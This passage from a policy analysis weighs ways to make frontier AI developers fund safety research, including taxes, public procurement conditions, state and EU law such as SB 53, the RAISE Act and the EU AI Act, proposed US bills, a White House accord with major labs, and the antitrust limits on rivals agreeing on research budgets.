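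Gan cites a finding that taxes on AI development itself fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A tax high enough to restrain a cautious company may hardly affect one that is sure its models are safe, and the second company may be more dangerous. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that governments reward companies for moving compute and staff away from automated AI research if it becomes too risky. But companies could move those resources to serving customers and building applications, and so qualify without funding any more safety research.

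Public buyers can set conditions without a new law. For example, a health service could buy only from companies that publish their models' error rates and fund a set amount of research on wrong medical answers. These conditions affect only companies that want the contract, and a frontier company with more demand than its chips can serve may decline.

Shareholders have the least power at companies where founders control most of the votes, such as Meta and, once its shares go on sale, Anthropic. Investors there can still ask for figures on research spending, and their questions may embarrass the directors.

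### What the laws require

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets how much a company must spend on research. They mostly require companies to describe what they do about serious risks and to report when something goes wrong.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
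| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure |

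SB 53's fullest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law can hold a company to a research budget that the company has set, though it doesn't set one itself. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A promise in the framework to spend 8% of research compute on safety would therefore have some legal force. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first publish their compute reports in this framework, then move them to financial filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

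This approach has limits. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident, so a promise to study bias or everyday errors would be out of place in it. A $1 million penalty is also only 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the way California applies the law will have effects elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

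New York's law also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The audits in Illinois are new for a state law, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). If a developer writes a funding promise into its framework and its auditor checks compliance with that framework, the Illinois audits could provide the yearly check that OpenAI's pledge lacked.

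Europe can impose much larger fines. The Next Web (August 2026) reports that the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, 3% is $600 million. The EU also comes closest to a rule on funding, in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Signatories agree that their top managers will oversee whether the people responsible for serious risks have appropriate staff, money and compute. The code doesn't define how much is appropriate. Still, a regulator could ask a signatory how it had decided, and a company that kept refusing its safety team's requests for chips would find that awkward to explain.

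The US Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Transformer (December 2026), a newsletter on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
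| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

None of these provisions sets a minimum for research, but two of the proposals would give companies more reason to do it. Approval before release would work like the required audit, because a company that couldn't show its model is safe couldn't sell it. The liability in the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for some harm to people who aren't their customers, which they now have the least reason to study. Most of that draft's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

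### Promises that rivals make together

A company that raises its safety budget when its rivals don't may fall behind, so it has more reason to commit to a level of funding if they do too. In late September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

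The accord at first had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then. These commitments are easier to check than OpenAI's pledge, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no date for finishing, and the deadlines don't specify any amount of money, staff or compute, so a company could meet the first deadline with a team of three.

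Rivals that go further and agree on their budgets could have trouble with competition law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

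Similar public statements by several people aren't by themselves an agreement, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies coordinated. A signed contract on research budgets would be easier to prove, and its legality would probably depend on what it restricted. If four companies each agreed to spend at least $300 million a year on safety research, they could still buy as many chips and serve as many customers as they liked. If they agreed to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, and couldn't get more chips that year, they would have to take 20 percentage points of compute from customers and capability research. Subscribers could then complain of slower service or later models. A fixed sum is therefore safer in court, though a share of compute keeps up better with a company's growth.

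US law is fairly lenient towards joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts have to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. If companies notify the government of the venture and later lose an antitrust suit over it, they pay only the actual damages instead of triple. Rivals could therefore fund a shared programme on hallucinations or hidden goals with less legal risk than if they agreed to slow down AI development.

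Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of joint research programmes. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement on AI research should therefore set a minimum level of funding and leave every company free to spend more, publish first and release a safer product than its rivals.

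If the companies checked on each other by sharing detailed, current data on how they use their chips, that data could also help them coordinate prices or launches. They could instead send the data to an auditor, who would tell them only whether each company had met the minimum.

Legislators could remove most of the legal risk by requiring the same minimum of every company, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. US courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask for such a law. A waiver like the one Amodei wants would be quicker but less popular. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman's position is right for a promise that a company makes alone. OpenAI could publish a yearly minimum for its own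 safety research, with an auditor and a penalty for missing it, without getting a waiver or consulting competitors.
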